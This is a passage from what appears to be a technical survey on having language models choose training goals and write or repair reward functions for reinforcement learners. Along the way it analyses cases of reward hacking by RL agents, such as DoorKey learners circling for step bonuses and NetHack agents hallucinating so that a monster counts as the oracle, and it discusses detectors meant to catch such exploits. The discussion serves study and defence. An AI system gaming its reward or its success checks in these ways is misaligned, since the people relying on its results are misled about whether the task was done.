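But progress on a goal does not show whether the goal is worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to make that judgement. The learner measured its own progress on every task, GPT-3 classified tasks as interesting or boring given what the learner could already do, and the system multiplied the sampling weight of boring tasks by 0.001. *OMNI* tested this in a version of Crafter with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones, such as collecting a specific number of pieces of wood, and 1,023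 that always counted as failures.

| Method of choosing tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By progress | 55 | 9 |
| By progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counted as learned at a success rate of 20%. The language model filtered out boring tasks, which ELLM had no way to do, and the learner's own record guided the rest of the selection. Zhang and colleagues had built the boring tasks to be distracting, though, and "collect seven wood" is easier to recognise as pointless than most bad goals. With a factor of 0.001, a useful task that the model wrongly called boring would also get almost no practice.

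Measuring progress becomes expensive when there are thousands of goals. Testing the learner on each one takes too many episodes, and recording only the goals it happens to practise misses what it has learned about similar ones. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Gaven, Carta and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the learner's chance of success at any goal from its wording. The estimated progress is

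|predicted success now − predicted success some time ago|

A goal that has risen from 0.30 to 0.55 scores 0.25, and one that has stayed at 0 or 0.98 scores 0. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.2, so the learner also returns to skills it is forgetting.

The test environment was Little-Zoo, a text world with 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved raising a carnivore, the hardest kind. Over 500,000 episodes and eight seeds, this method was the only one to reach 90% success in every category without expert help. On goals it had never practised, its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

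A method that used expert-made groups of goals still learned faster, because its random exploration reached the rare carnivore goals more often. Gaven and colleagues' learner picks a single goal at random on at least a fifth of its episodes. At that minimum rate, it randomly picks a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 episodes. The other method chooses among five groups, one of which holds all the impossible goals, so a random choice picks the carnivore group one time in five.

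### Goals the learner has never reached

Measured progress can't distinguish an impossible goal from one that is just a step away, because it is zero for any goal the learner has never reached. This limitation matters for the missing pickaxe. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, use a language model to tell these cases apart. Before training, they ask the model which goals on a fixed list help with which others, and which skills would indicate that the learner is ready for a given goal.

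The method uses the answers to the first question to value each goal by what it unlocks. Suppose the model rates the link from wood pickaxe to stone at 0.9 and the link from stone to furnace at 0.8, and the method multiplies by a further 0.9 for each link. The pickaxe is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.58 of the furnace's importance, so progress on the pickaxe counts even if the learner has never placed a furnace. The method uses the answers to the second question to estimate the learner's readiness for a goal as a weighted average of its success at the indicator skills. If the only indicator for collecting 64 pieces of wood is collecting 32, and the learner does that 70% of the time, its readiness to collect 64 is 0.7, even though its success rate at 64 is still zero.

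Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a larger game in the same family. For each target goal, they trained agents with five random seeds for about 1.5 billion steps.

| Target | With the model's estimates | Progress only |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 44% | 2% |
| Collect 64 wood | 17% | 0% |
| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% |

Learners that practised only the target had 0% success in every case. The progress-only method was a weak baseline because it counted only progress on the target, which gave it no basis for choosing between stepping stones. When all 256 goals mattered equally, the model's estimates sped up learning modestly but did not clearly improve the final results. For learners that could reuse whole skills as single actions, average success rose from 25.5% to 31.3%. Most of the benefit came from knowing what each goal unlocks. The readiness estimates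 sometimes sped up learning but delayed it for the furnace.

Pappalardo and colleagues came close to testing bad advice when they shuffled the names of the goals in the model's answers about what unlocks what. Some of the benefit remained, but this is limited evidence of robustness because, in the successful runs for the dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled answers happened to give a high value to a true prerequisite, such as the wooden pickaxe for the furnace. Deliberately misleading answers would have been a harder test.

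Even a correct goal can be too difficult to learn from a reward for success alone. *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm on five household tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. When human experts chose the subgoals, the arm succeeded between 0% and 11.8% of the time. Success rose to between 60.6% and 99.8% when GPT-4o mini chose the subgoals and generated versions of each, ordered from easy to hard, and a standard algorithm adjusted the difficulty to the learner. A curriculum designed entirely by experts did better on three of the five tasks, though the experts needed several attempts.

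### Leaving the choice to the model

Some recent systems give language models a larger role. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent for three-dimensional games that practises tasks set by one Gemini model, while another scores recordings of its attempts from 0 to 100. The task-setting model receives these scores and can then concentrate on weak skills. In ASKA, a game the agent had not trained on, it first received passing scores on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and by the end on all of them. This is weak evidence about goal suggestion, because people had written those tasks and the model that awarded the final scores had also supplied the training rewards. A separate run, in which Gemini set the tasks, provides better evidence. When people then directed the trained agent through the game, it got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

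Other studies give reasons for an outside check on the model's choices. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that a language model left to set its own goals tended to repeat itself, was sensitive to the wording of its prompt and had trouble choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with people who were free to choose what to learn. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either settled on a single solution or performed surprisingly poorly. Copies of the same model also behaved much alike, so asking the same model again may not reliably find the goals it left out.

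## Having a language model write the reward function and choosing by trial

A faulty reward function can do more harm than a poor goal, because it can teach a learner the wrong task, while a poor goal mostly wastes the learner's time. Researchers have still let language models write reward functions quite freely. They can do this because they train a learner on each reward function, measure how well it then performs the real task, and keep the function that worked best.

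### Reward and fitness

The reward function guides the learner during training. This approach needs a separate *fitness function*, a trusted measure of how well a finished policy does the task. In DoorKey, a policy's fitness could be the share of 100 test episodes in which it reaches the goal.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, build on a definition by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The *reward design problem* is to find the reward function R with the highest value of

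F(A(R))

where A is a fixed training procedure, A(R) is the policy it produces when the learner trains on R, and F is the fitness function. The same reward function can produce a good policy in one run and a bad one in the next, so *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) defines the target as the expected value of F(A(R)).

The formula puts no condition on R itself. The DoorKey reward function that taught a learner to walk in circles had a fitness of only about 0.05, so almost any working reward function would have beaten it, without anyone having to spot the flaw in the code.

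Training the learner directly on F would be simpler than using R, but success is usually too rare to learn from, as it was for the unaided learners on the 8×8 grid. Ranking finished policies by F is easier, provided at least some of them succeed.

People worked this way by hand long before language models. Ma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. Automated searches for reward functions go back to at least 2009. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the flexible searches needed many trials, and those that needed fewer could only adjust a form that a person had specified. A language model can write free-form code and still make reasonable first guesses.

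### How Eureka searches

Eureka used GPT-4 to write the rewards. One search goes as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's code that defines what the learner can observe. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task and general tips on writing rewards, but no sample reward function for the task.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
3. A separate learner trains on each candidate whose code runs, and Eureka measures the fitness of the resulting policy.
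4. Eureka picks the candidate with the highest fitness and turns its training record into text, listing the fitness and the value of each part of the reward at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning code and this summary, and writes the next 16 candidates.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the fittest reward function from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches for each task, or up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 training runs per task and 11,600 across their 29 tasks, not counting the final tests. This was feasible because their simulator, IsaacGym, runs on graphics processors and can speed up learning as much as a thousandfold. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight such processors.

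Writing many candidates makes it likely that at least one will run. If each candidate fails to run with probability p, independently of the others, all candidates in a batch of 16 fail with probability p¹⁶. This is 18.5% for p = 0.9 and about 1 in 65,000 for p = 0.5. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 candidates ran.

Independence between candidates is a strong assumption, though. If the prompt omits a fact about the interface, every candidate may contain the same mistake, and a thousand samples would be little better than 16. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, interface errors did depend largely on what the prompt described.

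Code that runs can still be a bad reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a round of Eureka with eight candidates instead of 16, on a task where a robot arm presses a button. All eight passed the checks for coding errors. After a million training steps with each, the best candidate had produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst had produced one that never succeeded.

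The text summary helps GPT-4 fix the best-scoring reward function. The prompt suggests rescaling any part of the reward that is much larger than the others, rewriting or dropping a part whose value hardly changes, and starting over if success stays near zero. In a published example where a robot hand has to turn an object, the original code adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand gets more reward for keeping its fingers away. The revised code replaces this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows, and adds a penalty for turning the object too fast. When GPT-4 saw only the summary's fitness values, the average score on the IsaacGym tasks dropped by 28.6%.

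Eureka guards against bad advice very differently from the older systems. Maclin and Shavlik's learner absorbed the advice and then had to unlearn whatever was wrong with it. Eureka trains a separate learner on each reward function and, if the function is bad, discards both, so a bad function wastes one training run but doesn't affect the next learner. Eureka can therefore use the riskiest form of advice, which can change what the learner is learning, without any guarantee about the reward itself.

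### What the headline figures count

Eureka's results attracted attention because its reward functions were compared with the ones that came with the tasks, written by the researchers who had designed them. Nine of the tasks came from IsaacGym and 20 from a collection of two-handed manipulation problems. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. These figures were obtained with a 2023 language model and now matter mainly as history, but later papers still use the same kind of comparison.

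The 83% figure includes ties. Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks: all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the other 20.

The 52% is an average of normalised scores:

(Eureka − sparse) ÷ |human − sparse|

Each term is the fitness that learners reached with one kind of reward, and "sparse" means training directly on the fitness function. A score of 1 matches the fitness reached with the human reward. Some scores were extremely high, so Ma and colleagues limited each score to the range 0 to 3 before averaging. The mean of 1.52 would have been the same if about a quarter of the tasks had reached the limit of 3 and the rest had only matched the human reward, so the typical task may not have improved by half.

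Eureka also used the same fitness function to select rewards and to score them. It chose the fittest candidate in each round and then the fittest across rounds, and the main results take the best of five searches. Each human reward was a single fixed function, although its designers had presumably tuned it earlier. Selecting on the final measure is legitimate when that measure is the goal, but the comparison is between the best of up to 400 attempts and a single one. The training settings, however, favoured the human rewards. Ma and colleagues kept the benchmarks' settings, which were tuned to make those rewards work well, and retuning the settings for Eureka might have widened its lead.

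Selection also favors lucky candidates, because each one was trained only once. Suppose all 16 candidates are mediocre, and each produces a good policy in one run out of five. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%, and the next round would then build on a fluke. Ma and colleagues trained the final reward function five more times and reported the average, which guards the published score against this luck but doesn't help the search.

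Comparing Eureka's rewards with the human-written ones gives a better reason to judge rewards by outcomes, because an expert who accepted only familiar-looking rewards would have rejected some of the best. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones on the same training data, and a few correlated negatively yet performed much better. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later measured how close generated rewards were to those supplied with the benchmarks, on two sets of simulated robot tasks. Closeness hardly predicted success, with rank correlations of −0.08 and 0.08.

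### Templates and human judges

Other researchers tried to make the advice safer by restricting what the model could write. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model restate an instruction in a fixed template that describes a movement. In a second request, they had it turn this description into code that set the parameters of ready-made reward terms. A planning program then worked out the robot's movements without training a policy, and a person could type corrections.

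A template prevents many mistakes, but it also excludes any reward that its author did not foresee. Ma and colleagues tested the template approach with trained policies in place of the planner, and built its reward terms from parts of the human rewards where possible. The approach did about as well as Eureka at simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse at complicated ones. For a running humanoid, its reward set only a torso height, a speed and a direction, and the normalised score was 0, no better than training on the fitness function. Its reward for pouring from a kettle with two hands led to 7% success. Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both methods had tried 16 rewards, so free-form code had helped before any revision.

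Text2Reward, another system from 2023, lets the language model write free-form code and can use a person as judge. The language model works from a hand-written outline of the environment and receives error messages until its code runs. In the interactive version, a person watches videos of the trained robot and describes what should change. The system does not search automatically for a better reward. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Text2Reward stayed below 15% success on two long robot-arm tasks. The paper's own method came close to 100% by using a progress score from a single query for potential-based shaping.

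A human judge can notice things that a fitness function leaves out. Ma and colleagues tested this with a humanoid whose fitness was its speed. A person commented on its gait in everyday language, and GPT-4 used the comments to revise one reward function at a time. The resulting humanoid ran somewhat slower than the fittest one, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred how it moved. Somebody has to watch every attempt, which limits the search to far fewer candidates.

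### Searching more cleverly

A weakness of Eureka's search is that each round starts from the previous round's best reward function, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Later methods keep a record of more of their past attempts.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the reward functions in a tree whose branches are series of revisions. To decide which branch to extend, the method computes

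score + λ × (√(2 ln(N + 1) ÷ n) + estimate)

The score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, reflects the fitness the branch has reached. N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number to the branch. If the parent has had 10 visits, the square root is 2.19 for a branch with one visit and 0.73 for a branch with nine, which favors branches that have been visited less. The estimate is the language model's rating of whether the reward could produce an expert policy, and λ falls during the search. This rating affects which reward functions the method tries next, but the method chooses the final one by fitness.

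*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best reward functions from all rounds and gives the language model three roles. An "Explorer" proposes unusual rewards, a "Guardian" makes cautious improvements to the best one, and an "Evolver" combines two good ones. The Explorer gets more of the budget early on, and the other two get more later. On a task with a robot hand, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average and the Guardian's 18.8. Most of the unusual ideas were evidently poor, but this matters little if the search tests them all and needs only a few good ones.

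Both papers report large gains over Eureka at the same budget of 80 candidates. Much of the difference comes from one task, FrankaCabinet, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The human reward achieves only about 11% or 12% success on this task, and dividing by such a small number produces normalised scores as high as 10.7. Ma and colleagues capped normalised scores at 3, but neither paper does this when averaging. The last column below leaves FrankaCabinet out.

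| Experiment and language model | Method | Mean score, all tasks | Mean score without FrankaCabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

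The methods rank in the same order, but with GPT-4o the advantage of tree search shrinks from 0.68 to 0.15. It remains much larger with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. This may be because careful search matters most when the model's individual guesses are poor.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares published methods more fairly by running them in one common program. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards, and most searches trained 40 policies. Across 21 robot tasks, REvolve (Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to evolve several separate groups of reward functions, did best overall of six published methods. None of the other five was consistently better than the rest, so tree search had no clear lead over Eureka. The paper also tested 30 individual design choices. Only four clearly helped, and they were simple ones, such as summarising the feedback and showing the model the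 last four turns of the search.

More trials help, with diminishing returns. When Chang and colleagues had two robot hands remove a pen's cap, the success rate rose from 39% after one round of 16 candidates to 90% after five rounds and 92% after seven. Such gains could come from the revisions or merely from the larger number of attempts.

### Testing cheaply before training

Tree search and roles still require a training run for every candidate. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, try to avoid most of these runs for a robot that has to cross a crowd. They test reward functions in three stages:

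1. Eight candidates evolve over ten generations with no training at all. The method scores each candidate on recorded journeys, by how closely its ranking of them agrees with simple rules that put success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions.
2. The candidates go through 16 rounds of revision, each based on a short training run of 8,000 steps with a small policy.
3. They go through three final rounds with full training runs of 10 million steps.

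With eight candidates, the last stage needs 24 full runs. The final robot reached its destination in 93.2% of episodes, compared with 86.7% for Eureka's reward and 89.4% for the hand-written one. Most of the gain came before the last stage, with success at 90.1% using the first stage's reward and 92.9% using the second's. Full training then made little difference to success but cut collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%.

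The first stage applies the old advice to check before use and takes only minutes of computing per generation, but it can reject a good reward function that happens to rank the recordings in an unexpected order. Zhao and colleagues found similar distributions of performance across the three stages, which is encouraging but does not show that each candidate kept its rank.

CARD, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, uses a similar check. It trains on a new reward function only if that function ranks stored successful attempts above failed ones. In the comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD used about a tenth of the training steps. It performed worse than the other methods, but the gap in performance was much smaller than the reduction in training.

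Narrowing the search also reduces the number of trials. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write one piece of reward code for each requirement, such as using little energy. A second prompt checks and corrects each piece separately, and the search then adjusts only the weights on the pieces. When the researchers set one weight wrong by a factor of 500, the search needed an average of 5.2 rounds to meet all requirements, with five sets of weights per round, or about 26 trials. The method was tested on only one simulated task, and it requires a person who can state the requirements as numbers.

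### When the fitness function is wrong or missing

All these searches depend on the fitness function, rather than the reward function, being right. If it is wrong, a better search will find better ways to exploit it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives several examples. Of 67 policies trained for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the human raters found all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

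Zhao and colleagues' crowd robot shows a milder version of the problem. It succeeded more often and had fewer collisions than the robot with the hand-written reward, but it spent 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.2% for the other robot. Searching can't determine how much that matters, so whoever chooses the fitness function has to decide.

Many tasks have no fitness function. For these, *RDA* (2026) uses a model that looks at images of the trained robot and judges whether it has completed each part of the task. One method in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used such a judge instead of the benchmark scores, and it outranked most of the methods that used the scores. But the judge can assess only what the images show, and some things, such as contact force, are hard to see. When people rated videos of the robots, their ratings correlated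 strongly with the benchmark scores for a robot arm on a table (0.78), but only weakly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 automatic judges of robot manipulation, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

When one model writes both the reward and the test, the two may also not be independent. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses for comparison a version of Eureka in which GPT-6 Astra builds the task environment and an evaluator, then writes the rewards. If the evaluator and the rewards share a mistake about the task, the evaluator may approve behaviour that the rewards wrongly encourage.

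Even a sound fitness function gives no guidance if every policy scores zero. The search for a reward function then has the same problem the learner had, because it rarely sees success. On a task in which two hands lift a pot, all of Chang and colleagues' first-round rewards scored zero. A search that relied only on ranking would have had no basis for choosing among them, but their Explorer found a working reward by analyzing the failures.

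### When every trial is expensive

The other requirement is a fast simulator, because training costs far more than querying the model. Li and colleagues report that a full run of Eurekaverse, a related system that generates training environments, takes about $15 of language-model calls and uses eight graphics processors for about 24 hours. The version of Eureka with GPT-6 Astra tried only two candidates in each of two rounds, to match the training budget of the methods it was compared with.

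A search like Eureka's is impractical on a physical robot. If one training run took ten hours, a search with 80 candidates would occupy the robot continuously for 33 days, and Eureka's five searches would take more than five months. Some candidates would also teach the robot to fall over or strain its joints before anyone had measured their fitness.

The usual solution is to search in simulation and transfer the best candidate to the robot, but a reward that works in simulation may depend on details that the real world lacks. Researchers call the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the physical robot the *sim-to-real gap*.

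DrEureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, adapts the search to policies that are trained in simulation and then run on a real robot. Its prompt asks for stable, smooth motion, so that the rewards discourage movements that work in simulation but are too violent for a real motor. After the search, it varies each physical property of the simulation, such as friction, and records the range over which the trained policy still succeeds. The language model then proposes ranges within these limits, and new policies are trained in simulations whose properties vary over the proposed ranges. A policy that works in many slightly different simulations is more likely to work in the real world. The long search takes place in simulation, so the researchers need the robot only at the end, to compare these new policies.

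## Finding and repairing faults in a written reward function

When it is impractical to run enough trials for a search like Eureka's, it may be better to find the fault in a reward function and fix it. Wang and colleagues, whose DoorKey results were discussed earlier, treat reward writing as this kind of debugging.

### Three faults

In a study of reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from a short description of each task, one of the most damaging faults was rewarding mere activity, termed *reward flooding* in the study. For example, a DoorKey learner walked in circles because each forward step earned a reward of 0.02.

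Over a whole episode, circling earns more reward than going straight to the goal. An episode on the 8×8 grid lasts up to 640 steps, and *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calculates that a learner taking a direct route of 18 steps earns about 0.97. A learner that instead circles a 3×3 block of cells takes eight forward steps and four turns per lap. Two thirds of its steps are therefore rewarded, and over a full episode it collects 640 × ⅔ × 0.02, or about 8.5. Reaching the goal would end the episode and stop these rewards. Discounting reduces the difference, but circling still earns more.

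Misread interfaces were also common. In DoorKey, action 0 turns left, 1 turns right and 2 moves forward. If a language model writes code that treats the first four action numbers as four directions, its "bonus for moving" may reward the learner for spinning on the spot. The code may also look up information that the environment does not supply. In Python, such a lookup can return a default value instead of raising an error, so the code runs normally but never gives the bonus. Official documentation can mislead too. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* lists the toggle action as unused, although the learner needs it to open doors.

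The rarest fault was a bonus too small to affect learning. If the learner gets a reward of 0.001 for picking up the key, its estimates hardly change, and the ordinary noise of training hides the difference. Wang and colleagues found this fault hard to identify because a learner with a tiny bonus looks much like one that is failing for another reason.

### The repair loop

The repair method works as follows:

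1. The language model writes a reward function, and a program runs it on dummy inputs. If the code fails, the model sees the error and gets up to three more tries.
2. A learner trains on the function for 500 episodes, in what is called a probe run.
3. If the learner succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, the repairs stop.
4. Otherwise, a program checks the results against the warning rules below.
5. The language model receives its own code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of known faults, and rewrites the function. Steps 2 to 5 run up to three times.
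6. A new learner trains on the final function for 3,000 episodes.

| Warning | Result of the probe run |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking (earning reward in an unintended way) | Average reward above 0.5, success below 20% |
| Bonuses too weak | Average reward below 0.1, success below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | Success between 10% and 70%, with less than 5 points of improvement, after more than 1,000 episodes |

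The rule for stalled learning can never apply in a probe of 500 episodes. Wang and colleagues kept it for longer probes.

In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. A learner could collect about 6 by picking up the key and then doing nothing useful, which was roughly four times the combined reward for the key, the door and the goal. The probe learner succeeded 29% of the time. The first rewrite removed the reward for holding the key and added one for progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%. The second increased the rewards for the key and the door to 0.5 each and added more rewards for exploring, and success reached 78%. The third dropped the continuous exploration rewards and added a penalty for going 60 steps without progress. After full training on this version, the learner succeeded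 99% of the time.

Success was never below 20% in this example, so by the published thresholds no warning should have appeared. The fixed list was probably more useful. It includes an instruction not to add per-step bonuses and a suggestion to track progress by position, and the first rewrite did almost exactly that.

The loop always continues from the latest version of the reward function, even if an earlier one did better, and after a third rewrite it begins full training without another probe. Eureka's search avoids both risks.

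### Where repair helped and where advice hurt

Wang and colleagues compared learners on nine grid tasks, with Haiku writing the rewards. These are average success rates over ten seeds for six of the tasks:

| Task | No advice | One attempt | After repair | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
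| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The largest gains came on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where unaided learners rarely succeed and the route to the goal has obvious milestones. On KeyCorridor, the repaired rewards did far better than the hand-written one, though results varied widely between seeds. On the 5×5 DoorKey grid, Haiku's first attempts lowered the success rate, and repair brought it back to 99.7%.

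In LavaGap the learner must get past lava, and in FourRooms it must find a goal in four connected rooms. Neither task has a key or a locked door to reward, and unaided learners already reach the goal often enough to learn from it. Extra rewards therefore offered little benefit and could distract the learner. The problem also affects hand-written rewards, since the hand-written reward did worst of all in FourRooms. Repair recovered some of the lost performance on both tasks, and the remaining shortfalls are small compared with the variation between seeds.

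The loop cannot detect that a task needs no advice, because it never runs a learner without any. An extra probe of 500 episodes without advice would add about a ninth to the maximum budget of 4,500 episodes, and on LavaGap it might have shown that the advice was doing harm.

### The warnings or the list

The repair prompts also included the list of known faults, so comparing a single attempt with repair does not show what caused the gain. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the repairs while withholding parts of the feedback.

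| What the model received before each rewrite | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, the list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

When the model saw only the success rate and average reward, it had to write a better reward function from those numbers. On KeyCorridor, the result was no better than with no advice, so extra attempts do not explain the gain. Adding the list closed about two thirds of the gap to the full method on DoorKey and almost four fifths on KeyCorridor.

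The evidence that the warnings help is much weaker. They added 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but the 95% intervals run from −1.8 to 30.3 and from −13.6 to 46.7. The DoorKey difference comes almost entirely from one seed, where success was 1% with the list alone and 100% with the warnings added. Averaged over ten seeds, that 99-point difference adds 9.9 points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model which mistakes are common, rather than from diagnosing the function it has just written. If so, a list of common mistakes belongs in the first prompt. Haiku's single attempts did better on both tasks when the first prompt included checks for them along with a complete description of the interface.

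General advice on writing rewards may not help everywhere. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested such tips among 30 design choices on robot tasks and found no clear benefit from them. Wang and colleagues' list was more specific, and even included the action number for "forward". A stronger language model may also have learned the general tips already.

The same paper measured how repeated rewriting changes the distance between a reward function and the benchmark's own reward. This distance is zero when two reward functions lead to the same best policies. Over five rounds of rewriting on robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. The trained policies improved anyway, which fits the earlier finding that closeness to the benchmark's reward hardly predicts success.

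### False alarms

High reward with low success triggers the warning about reward hacking, but a learner that is halfway to a solution also fits this description. If picking up the key and opening the door each give a reward of 0.5, a learner that usually opens the door but rarely finds the goal receives about 1 per episode and triggers the warning. The language model may then remove the bonuses that got the learner to the door.

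Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened on KeyCorridor. In a rerun with three seeds, removing the reward-hacking detector raised success there from 71% to 100%, but made little difference on DoorKey. They conclude that the detector was causing harmful rewrites. The loop rewrites any function below 95% success, with or without a warning, so the harm would have to come from what the warning led the model to change.

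But three seeds are too few to establish this. In the same experiment, removing the rule for stalled learning reduced KeyCorridor success from 71% to 18%, although that rule could not have produced a warning. Chance could explain that 53-point drop, so it could also explain a 29-point rise.

Another of their tests supports the opposite conclusion. In runs with up to five seeds, raising the average reward needed for a hacking warning from 0.5 to 1.0, which should reduce false alarms, lowered KeyCorridor success from 53.2% to 48.2%. Reducing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which should produce more false alarms, raised success to 74.0%. Across their small reruns with the standard settings, average KeyCorridor success ranged from about 35% to 71%, so the main result of 86.7% is probably on the high side.

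The evidence is much clearer for two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no success criterion, so the program always recorded 0% success, even when average reward was around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares the two halves of the probe run and gives a warning if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms, but the repaired rewards still did no better than those written in a single attempt. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,215 with repair and 2,190 without it.

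Longer probes may also help, because they give the rules more evidence. On KeyCorridor, the success rate was 40% with probes of 500 episodes and 100% with probes of 800, again over only three seeds. The plan-repair system of Efthymiadis and colleagues likewise waited a few hundred episodes before treating a plan as possibly wrong.

### When the success test is wrong

All the warning rules for the grid tasks depend on an accurate measure of success. An older case shows what can happen without one. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game where the player explores a dungeon and fights monsters. The language model, Llama 2, read pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and chose the one that suggested more progress. It did not write reward code.

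A smaller network then learned a score r for each message, so that the chance of preferring message a to message b was

e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

For example, if opening a door scores 2 and bumping into a wall scores 0, the predicted chance of preferring the door is 0.88. The agent received a message's score as its reward, except that scores in the lower half counted as zero.

Klissarov and colleagues also divided the reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, and endless repetition yields only about 1.2 in total. This simple division guards against reward flooding. If applied to the 0.02 for each forward step in DoorKey, it would limit the total to about 0.024 per episode. Without it, the NetHack agents got stuck in loops, pursuing objects they could not use with their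 available actions.

Agents trained only on a reward based on the model's preferences achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. They also killed their own pet less often, in about a third of episodes. Agents trained on the score did so in 99.4% of episodes, because killing the pet earns points.

One task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both the task reward and the model's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, while earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But the agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of steps until they met a yellow mold, then killed and ate it, which made them hallucinate. They then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it looked like the oracle. The task's reward function checked only whether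 a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so it counted this as success.

The agents were thus exploiting the task's own reward, using skills they had learned from the model's reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick. Klissarov and colleagues use the term *misalignment by composition* for cases where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to unwanted behaviour when combined. Testing each reward separately would not have revealed the problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a later survey, makes the related point that each component added in reward shaping gives the learner something new to exploit.

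Wang and colleagues' rules would not have caught this fault either. A success rate of 30% is too high to trigger the reward-hacking warning, and at 95% their loop would have accepted the reward function as finished, so someone has to watch what the agent does to catch the fault.

Klissarov and colleagues removed the trick in two ways. When they reworded the prompt without much changing its meaning, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. Relying on rewording would be unwise, since nobody could have predicted which wording would work. They also corrected the test so that success did not count while the agent was hallucinating. Agents still solved this version, though less often. Correcting the test is the sounder repair because the trick then no longer counts as success, whatever reward the agent trains on.

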